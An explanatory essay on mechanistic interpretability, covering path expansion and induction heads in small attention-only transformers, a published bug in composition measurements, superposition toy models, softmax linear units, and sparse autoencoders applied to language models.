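$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; \big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

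Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. Each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The direct route, $W_U W_E$, is equivalent to a transformer with no blocks, and every other route goes through one attention head.

Each head therefore comes down to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{OV circuit: } W_U W^h_{OV} W_E \qquad\qquad \text{QK circuit: } W_E^{T} W^h_{QK} W_E$$

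An entry in the QK table gives the score for attending from one token to another. An entry in the OV table gives the change in a possible next token's score if the head attends to a given earlier token. Both are readable in the sense the InceptionV1 researchers wanted, since each entry links two tokens with known meanings.

Together, the tables describe patterns of three tokens that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. An earlier token is followed by any amount of text, then the current token and the predicted one, as in "Keep … in mind". They found others by searching for large entries. If "Israel" appears in the text and the current token is "K", one head raises the score of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Others deal with quirks in how the model splits text. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but two ("R" and "alph") at the start of a paragraph, and some heads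 attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". Most heads use much of their capacity for copying, where an earlier token raises its own score in places where it could plausibly come next.

### A bug in the tables

The tables also let Elhage and colleagues find a mistake in the model by looking at its weights. A head stores a skip-trigram in two halves. The QK table links "keep" to the current token and the OV table links "keep" to the predicted one, so no entry depends on all three tokens.

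Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "keep" half of its attention when the current token is "in" or "at", and that attending fully to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" by 4. The correct phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" then both get a boost of 0.5 × 4 = 2, but so do "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV table doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues saw many such bugs in their one-layer models. They did not measure how much these bugs worsened the models' predictions, and larger models can presumably compensate for some of the errors with other parts.

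### How much the tables explain

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so twelve heads with two tables each have about 60 billion. The head itself is far smaller, since everything passes through 64 dimensions, but nobody has found a compact description that keeps the meaning of the entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to that of someone looking at a huge linear regression, who understands the algorithm but can't keep all of it in mind.

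The entries can also be misread. If two heads could do the same job, one of them may have a weight of zero because the other does it. QK scores are only comparable for the same current token. Adding 5 to every score for "in" would not change the attention pattern, because the softmax divides by the total.

That division causes a deeper problem because it makes skip-trigrams compete, so the effect of one earlier token depends on the others. Suppose that $e^{s}$ is 8 for "keep" and that the values for all other tokens in the text add up to 2. "Keep" then gets 80% of the attention. Adding a word for which $e^{s}$ is 30 lowers that share to 8/40, or 20%, although the entries for "keep" in both tables are the same as before.

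Readers of the paper later showed that this makes one-layer models capable of more than any list of skip-trigrams. Suppose the text contains either *a* or *b*, and either *c* or *d*, and the right answer is "yes" for *a* with *c* and for *b* with *d*, but "no" for the other two pairs. If each token simply adds its own amount to the advantage of "yes" over "no", the amounts must satisfy

$$a + c > 0, \quad b + d > 0, \quad a + d < 0, \quad b + c < 0$$

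The first pair of conditions makes the sum of all four amounts positive and the second pair makes it negative, so no such amounts exist. Two attention heads can still solve the task. One attends to *b* when it is present and then has no effect on the answer. Otherwise it attends to *c* or *d*, and adds to "yes" for *c* and to "no" for *d*. The other attends to *a* when it is present, again with no effect, and otherwise adds to "no" for *c* and to "yes" for *d*. The tables contain all the information needed to work this out, but a list of their largest entries would not reveal it. The frozen-attention trick has the same limit, since it explains the output given the attention pattern, and the pattern itself needs a separate analysis.

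### Induction heads

With a second attention layer, heads can use the output of earlier heads, which lets the model do things that a one-layer model cannot. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-, K- or V-composition, depending on whether the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's query, key or value. In the small two-layer models they studied, composition mainly served to form induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text.

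Take a text that contains "Mrs Dursley" and later another "Mrs". For simplicity, treat each word as one token. The model raises the score of "Dursley" in four steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At the position of "Dursley", it therefore writes into the stream that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In the second layer, at the later "Mrs", the induction head forms its query from the current token, "Mrs".
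3. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "Dursley" carries "Mrs", which matches the query, so the head attends to "Dursley". This is the K-composition.
4. Its OV circuit copies the token that it attends to, and the score of "Dursley" goes up.

Path expansion also works on the scores that decide where the head attends. If the previous-token head gives all its attention to the token just before, the part of the score that matters is

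$$s_{ij} = t_i^{T}\,\big(W_E^{T}\; W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\; W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\; W_E\big)\; t_{j-1}$$

The product in brackets is another table from tokens to tokens. If its entries are large where the row and column are the same token, the head attends to positions where the preceding token equals the current one. The token at position $j$ does not affect the score, though it matters for the copying.

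The formula also explains why one layer is not enough. In a one-layer model, the score depends on the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$, and step 3 needs the token at $j-1$. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this with a small change to the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every position with the key of the position before it, in a proportion learned during training:

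$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1. With this shortcut, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which ordinary one-layer models hardly learn to do. *Attention with Markov* reports a similar contrast on artificial data in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Transformers with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads on this data, but one-layer models could not develop them.

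### The evidence, and a correction

The clearest test used sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. In ordinary text, a head might seem to continue a pattern when it is only relying on which words usually go together. Random tokens have no such regularities, yet Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads still attended to the right places. Like the computer-drawn curves that the InceptionV1 researchers used, the test isolates the one property that the explanation is about.

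Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. According to the mechanism, the token table used to find matches and the one used to copy should both map tokens to themselves. Because the tables have billions of entries, they summarized them with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of such a table is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If it is positive, the tokens in the combination tend to raise their own scores. A random table should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both tables were overwhelmingly positive. By the same measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying.

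Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it. The following table for two tokens has eigenvalues 1 and 2, and yet the first token lowers its own score:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The test may also be circular, because Elhage and colleagues chose these heads for their strong K-composition and then tested a table that involves K-composition. They answer that strong composition does not indicate the sign of the eigenvalues.

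The measurement of composition itself contained an error. Elhage and colleagues quantified it by multiplying the matrices of an earlier and a later head, taking the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and dividing by the norms of the separate matrices. Their diagram of the two-layer model showed significant composition only through keys, and only with a single head in the first layer. After publication they discovered a bug in their own software library. To save time, it had reordered the matrices before it computed the norm. Reordering in this way is safe for eigenvalues, but not for this norm, as a small example shows:

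$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lVert PQ \rVert = 1, \quad \lVert QP \rVert = 0$$

The faulty number happened to be high for the link between an induction head and a previous-token head and to filter out most other links. In the corrected diagram, that link is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The four-step mechanism therefore still holds as a minimal version, but it was wrong to claim that this model contained almost no other composition.

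*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examined the same type of circuit more strictly and came to a similar conclusion. It started from a simple hypothesis, much like the published one, about one two-layer model without MLP layers. The tests could establish which components and computations mattered, but they did not produce an explanation that was fully specific or fully understandable to a person.

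Reading the weights does not carry over easily to bigger models either. Olsson and colleagues write that they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. For those models they defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens, and looked for indirect evidence about its role. They also saw signs that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, uses another mechanism, so heads that behave the same way can evidently have quite different weights. In that mechanism, the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and fetches their position in the text, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

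### What remained of the InceptionV1 method

Elhage and colleagues kept the central idea of *Visualizing Weights*, which is to multiply matrices together until a person can interpret both ends of the product. Here the ends are tokens instead of neurons, and people can already read tokens without feature visualizations or months of study. But describing the network only in terms of tokens leaves its intermediate features unidentified. It would miss something like a curve detector, which combines simpler features and then serves as an input to more complex ones.

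Elhage and colleagues also found a substitute for the small pictures of weights. A convolution has one set of weights for each offset, such as "two pixels to the left". They show that a sum of attention heads, each attending to a fixed offset, can express any convolution, so attention is a more general form of the same thing. A previous-token head is a convolution with an offset of one. Other heads are looser versions that attend to, for example, "the previous verb" instead of a fixed distance. Researchers should therefore be able to sort the weights between two units by attention head, as the InceptionV1 researchers sorted theirs by position. Whether the result is as clear depends on whether they know what each head does.

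Gradients, the Distill group's other way of computing expanded weights, are less reliable with attention. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in the keys hardly alters how that attention is distributed, so the gradient is close to zero. A researcher who relied on the gradient would conclude that the token before "Dursley" had little influence, even though the head could not have attended to "Dursley" without that token.

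### Do residual networks contain separate circuits at all?

In an online forum discussion of *Zoom In* by Olah and colleagues, one commenter, who had not yet read the essay, doubted that its claims could hold for networks with residual connections. The commenter thought the power of very deep residual networks counted against those claims. To the commenter, the many small additions in these networks looked more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than a decision tree that a person could follow.

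For the attention-only models, this was nearly the opposite of the truth. Their output splits exactly into separate terms because each layer only adds to the stream. With frozen attention, a model with two layers of 12 heads has 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two heads in a row, or 169 in all. To find out which paths matter, Elhage and colleagues removed all the two-head paths together by running the model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns and substituting outputs saved from earlier runs. Removing them changed the model's predictions only slightly. These paths do not include Q- and K-composition, which act through the attention patterns. The induction mechanism is a separable algorithm spread over two layers of a residual network, which is hard to reconcile with the commenter's picture.

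The result is weaker evidence about residual networks in general. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer's completely linear stream is unusual, and that even residual networks for images apply nonlinear functions to the stream or whenever a layer reads from it. The number of terms also grows quickly with depth. A 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer would have 13<sup>12</sup>, or about 23 trillion, paths, and an exact sum of that many parts explains little unless a few of them dominate. MLP layers make it impossible to split the sum in the same way, because they apply a nonlinear function between their input and output.

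Large models also compensate for damage, which makes their parts harder to tell apart. In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers removed one layer of attention heads from a language model, and a later layer appeared to take over its function. They also compared each layer's direct contribution to the output scores with how much the output changed when the layer was removed, and the two measures agreed much less than they had expected. Removing a layer may therefore make it look unimportant even when its direct contribution shows that it does a definite job.

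## How did polysemantic neurons lead to the theory of superposition?

Neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, or 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues examined it with feature visualization and saw a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron responds to these separate things rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

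Researchers can still describe each of these cases and follow some of the weights behind them, but a weight between two polysemantic neurons mixes all of their meanings.

### The car circuit

The car detector that responds to windows above wheels is two layers earlier, in mixed4c. It feeds several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect other things, dogs in particular, although that layer could have contained a similar car detector instead.

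Neuron 4e:55 alone could not have revealed that the network separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again. Because the network had already separated them, the mixing was not simply a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues therefore call polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate", and suggest that mixing features saves neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, a later layer can still distinguish them.

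A small invented example shows how. Suppose that a layer has two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$. A spaniel produces the activations (1, 0), a terrier (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). The next layer can recover all three:

$$\text{spaniel} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad \text{terrier} = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad \text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The next layer's outputs for spaniel, terrier and car are 0, 0 and 1 when the image shows a car, and 1, 0 and 0 when it shows a spaniel. Two polysemantic neurons therefore represent three features. The drawback is that a photograph of a spaniel next to a terrier produces the same activations as a car, (1, 1), so the next layer detects a car and no dogs.

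Real layers have much more room than this. In a space with $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A layer with hundreds of neurons could therefore hold far more features than neurons, with little overlap between any two features.

Olah and colleagues suspected superposition and listed it among the motifs they kept seeing in InceptionV1 and other models. The car circuit was the only example they worked through in their essay. They hoped to deal with polysemantic neurons either by training networks without them or by "unfolding" a trained network, which means rewriting it so that each unit has one meaning. Anthropic's researchers later tried both approaches.

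### A model small enough to check

When Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), they knew of no unambiguous demonstration that neural networks represent features in superposition. Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so they built an artificial network whose features they chose.

The network receives a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature, and compresses it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers. It then tries to recover the original:

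$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. The entry of $W^{T}W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the directions for features $i$ and $j$, and measures how strongly feature $j$ shows up in the output for feature $i$. When $i$ and $j$ are different, this is a false signal, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. The constant $b$ has one number per feature.

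They varied two properties of the data. Sparsity, $S$, is the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. If it is present, its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Importance, $I_i$, is the weight that errors on feature $i$ carry in training, which minimizes

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it represents depends on how often the features occur. If they are always present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If they are equally important and each is present in only 5% of inputs, it represents all five, with directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU, which never represented more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

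### Two features on one axis

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for one feature and ignore the other, so that $W = (1, 0)$, or it can put both on the same axis with opposite signs, so that $W = (1, -1)$. With opposite signs and no constant, the network stores $h = x_1 - x_2$ and recovers

$$x'_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad x'_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

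If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is present, with a value of 0.5, the outputs are 0 and 0.5. Both results are correct. If both features are present with these values, $h = 0.3$ and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong. Without the ReLU, the first feature's value of 0.8 would produce an output of −0.8 for the second, and the network would make an error whenever either feature appeared.

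Suppose each of the two features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Sharing the axis fails only when both are present, in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs, whereas dropping a feature fails whenever that feature is present, in 5% of inputs.

The size of the errors matters too. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is present, and let the second feature have importance $I$ against 1 for the first. When both are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the square of that smaller value averages 1/6. If the network ignores the second feature, the best it can do is always to guess the average value, $p/2$. The average losses are then

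$$L_{\text{share}} = \frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}, \qquad L_{\text{drop}} = I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

For equally important features with $p = 0.05$, the loss is about 0.0008 for sharing and 0.016 for dropping, or 19 times as much. The two losses are equal when

$$p = \frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

For equally important features, the threshold is $p = 4/7$, so sharing is better as long as each is present in less than about 57% of inputs. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%. A less important feature must be rarer to be worth the interference it causes.

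At the threshold, the better solution switches abruptly from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity and found sharp boundaries much like those their formulas predicted.

Interference is harder to avoid with more features. In the pentagon, a feature's direction has a dot product of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative signals but, on its own, would let the two positive ones through. The trained networks learn a slightly negative constant, which cuts off small false signals. They also learn longer directions, which make up for what the constant subtracts from the true signal.

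Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\hat W_i$ is that direction scaled to length 1. A feature with an axis to itself gets 1, and two features pointing in opposite directions each get 1/(1+1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features had values close to fractions like these, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedrons. Elhage and colleagues thought this pattern might be too neat to be true of real networks and was probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

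The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, and under what conditions. But the researchers built in its features, so it cannot show that a real network's activations are made up of separate features. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that it is unclear which of its results carry over to real networks.

A year later, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) provided some evidence from real language models. It used classifiers that had to detect a feature from the activations of only a few neurons. In early layers, the models used combinations of neurons to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to single features.

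The theory may also explain why MLP neurons are polysemantic despite their privileged basis. A network with many rare features may reduce its errors more by representing extra features than by giving each one its own neuron. A language model can use features for a huge number of things that come up rarely, such as the names of particular towns or people, so superposition is plausibly more severe there than in an image classifier.

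### Training networks without polysemantic neurons

Three months before the toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to design polysemantic neurons out of a transformer. They replaced the GeLU in its MLP layers, which acts on each neuron separately, with a function that makes the neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each activation in a layer by its softmax, a fraction that sums to one across the layer. Large activations suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that activates a single neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. But if a feature spreads over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1), each value falls to 1/4. The function therefore encourages the model to represent each feature with one neuron.

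To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, three evaluators looked at 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. With 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the gain was much smaller, from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues did not know why. Larger models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer than two minutes to understand.

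Neurons that had been baffling now made sense, especially in the first layers. Three of these, for example, fired on the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Late neurons often did the reverse, turning words into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, as part of writing "stragglers".

With SoLU alone, a model performed like an ordinary one that was 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with an extra normalization step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. But rescaling also undoes part of SoLU's effect. If SoLU shrinks a feature to a quarter of its size because the feature is spread over many neurons, the normalization can enlarge it again.

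To test whether features were hidden in this way, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after the normalization than before it. The sorting was not blinded, but the effect was large. The model had probably kept many features in superposition, in small activations that someone looking only at the strongest ones would miss.

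Elhage and colleagues took this as circumstantial evidence for the theory, since performance fell when superposition became difficult and recovered when it became possible again. They later noted that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore applies to strong activations and may be weak evidence of how many neurons have a single meaning.

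### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Anthropic abandoned this approach after a stronger attempt at it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports training models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature cannot spread over several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average loss, measured as language models measure it, is

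$$\text{A only: } \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82, \qquad \text{A or B: } \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that language models will generally prefer many ambiguous features to a few clear ones, even when they cannot use superposition. The argument depends on this way of measuring loss, and the same preference need not arise when a network minimizes squared errors. (Later work made the weights sparse instead of the activations.)

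Polysemanticity is something researchers observe about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, so it is a mistake to use the two words interchangeably, as people often do. Neurons can also be polysemantic simply because features do not line up with them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, but there is no superposition, since the layer has as many dimensions as features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give two units that each respond to one feature.

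Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so it has no neurons that could be polysemantic, but it can still represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected the pressure towards superposition to be even stronger there.

Some neurons may only look polysemantic. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 puzzled researchers until they worked out that these neurons help find the edges of objects. Cat faces and the fronts of cars, which both activate neuron 4e:55, could also share something that people have no word for, though this is unlikely.

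This affects which remedy can work. If features are merely rotated, researchers need to find the right axes, and there will be no more of them than there are neurons. With superposition, no choice of axes gives every feature its own, so researchers need to find more directions than the layer has dimensions. With ambiguous neurons like the one that fires for A or B, no analysis of that layer alone can recover which of the two features was present.

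### Sparse autoencoders

"Unfolding" a layer assumes superposition. Researchers treat the layer's activations as the compressed form of a much longer list in which most entries are zero, and try to recover that list. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, and the dictionary is the set of directions that the entries correspond to. Anthropic's version uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of an already trained model.

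An SAE approximates an activation vector $x$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, each of length 1:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and because of the ReLU it is never negative. Training adjusts the directions and the weights $W_e$ to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

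The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

In the example of two neurons that represent a spaniel, a terrier and a car, suppose the SAE's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for the spaniel, (0, 1) for the terrier and (0.71, 0.71) for the car. The SAE can accurately reconstruct the activations (1, 1) either as one unit of spaniel plus one unit of terrier, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or as 1.41 units of car, with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Training favours the second because its penalty is smaller. The SAE would therefore mistake a spaniel next to a terrier for a car, as the network does.

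Bricken and colleagues also tried more powerful dictionary learning algorithms. They chose the SAE partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract features the model itself can't access. An SAE is structured much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at recovering features.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, which they called the simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand. They used 8 billion activation vectors, tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. A member of the team rated the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not even guess what it represented.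 The median feature scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

An interpretable dictionary can still leave out much of what the layer does, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's predictions. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's improvement to those predictions, and the 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They warn that the rest may be the hardest to capture, since it probably comes from a long tail of rare features.

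It was unclear whether this would work on a model that people used until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Many features were highly abstract. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to both written descriptions and pictures of the bridge, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

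Templeton and colleagues then checked whether the features an SAE finds were just individual neurons found again. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In the Distill thread, by contrast, a researcher could identify a single neuron as a curve detector.

### What the features leave out

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The unexplained part may be noise, or it may contain features that the SAEs never learned. Templeton and colleagues found signs of unlearned features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

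Whether a concept is missing from the dictionary seems to depend on how rare it is. A concept was likely to get its own feature only if it appeared at least about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of working features in the dictionary. A dictionary with 12 million working features therefore captures concepts that appear at least about once in 12 million tokens, and capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take around a billion features. The sparse autoencoder may still represent a missing concept through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

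Larger dictionaries also waste more of their features. In the SAE with 34 million features, about 65% were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest SAE.

Making a dictionary larger can also divide one feature into several, which is called feature splitting. The smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. In the one-layer model, a feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, split into three. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third looked arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

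Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features and that a small dictionary summarizes it. If they are right, nobody has to find the one correct dictionary size. But drawing a circuit is then awkward, because the number of units in the diagram depends on the size the researcher chose. InceptionV1's neurons did not have this problem, since the network fixed their number.

With an SAE, researchers can name the features at both ends of a connection, but the weights between them remain hard to read. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, points out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing how one feature produces the next means following all of these neurons, and the resulting circuits can be too large to handle.

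Some researchers have since become less enthusiastic about SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did better than ones that used SAE features, particularly on kinds of text that were not in the training data. This result covers only one practical task, and a dictionary of unknown features is least useful when researchers already know which property they want to detect.

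Anthropic still used SAEs regularly in 2026. That June, its interpretability team described starting with transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and looking for the features that were active, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being in a test. The team can then search other transcripts for the same features. This doesn't require a complete dictionary, so the missing features for London boroughs matter less than they would for a full account of the model.

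Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice. To reduce this volume, Anthropic's team tried averaging the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and training the SAE on the averages. In one test, a model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about arithmetic and digits, while the averaged version's strongest feature was about incorrect answers in number puzzles.

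The averaged features lose some detail. Another model, given only the features, picked the correct turn from among ten 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% of the time with the ordinary one. But when it compared the two sets of features as complete descriptions of a turn, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the search for better units than neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used this to trace circuits through neurons. Sparsity concerns how few units a description needs, so a short list of neurons may still include polysemantic ones. But neurons are already part of the model, so tracing them involves no reconstruction error and no choice of dictionary size.

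## Does "feature" still mean the same thing, and is it tested the same way?

Researchers kept the word "feature" when SAE features replaced neurons as the units they study in language models. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had defined a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that gives one number for each input. Every neuron is a feature by this definition, and in practice they mostly studied single neurons. They used "meaningful feature" for one that responds to a property people can put into words, such as a floppy ear, and they had to prove that most features are meaningful.

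An SAE feature also fits this definition because its strength on each input is a single number, but researchers produce the feature by training an SAE.

### What changes when training produces the units

Unlike a neuron's activation, the strength of an SAE feature is computed only by the SAE, not by the language model. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested a view in between, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition keeps the neuron as the ideal case, but nobody can check it directly without the larger network.

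An SAE feature also has two directions, one that the SAE uses to detect the feature in the activations and another that it uses to rebuild the activations. Neel Nanda, who independently replicated the main results of *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two, or an angle of 60 degrees.

The directions differ because a good detector tilts away from the feature's neighbours to avoid responding to them. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature as (1, 0) and another as (0.6, 0.8). If the SAE read the first feature along (1, 0), it would register 0.6 when only the second was present. If it reads along (1, −0.75) instead, it gets 1 for the first feature and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second. "The direction of a feature" is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean the direction that represents the feature or the one that detects it.

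Feature splitting can produce narrow features. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A larger dictionary had separate features for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next word, and "the" in abstract algebra, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". One of their largest dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

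People would more naturally describe these cases with one feature for "the" and another for the subject. The SAE's training penalty discourages this, since one active feature is usually penalized less than two. But Bricken and colleagues suspect that the narrow features are partly real. A model that only added "words that follow *the*" to "words common in physics" would make vaguer predictions than one that treated the combination as its own case. They also concede that the "correct number of features" may not be well defined.

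### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 really detect curves, and noted that none of the seven is specific to curves. Some of the arguments have good counterparts for language models, and others have none.

| Argument | What it showed for curve detectors | Counterpart for SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to make the neuron fire contain curves | Little used, because text is hard to optimize |
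| Dataset examples | Photographs that make it fire strongly contain curves in the expected orientation | Snippets of text on which the feature fires |
| Synthetic examples | It fires for computer-drawn curves and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | Test sentences, though without a dial such as radius or angle |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector stops firing and the next one starts | None for most features, because text has no obvious equivalent of rotation |
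| Implementation | The weights from earlier neurons contain a method for detecting curves | Hard to trace, because each feature draws on many neurons |
| Use | Later neurons for circles and spirals use the detectors as expected | Effects on the model's output when researchers remove or strengthen the feature |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand roughly reproduce the detectors | None in *Towards Monosemanticity* |

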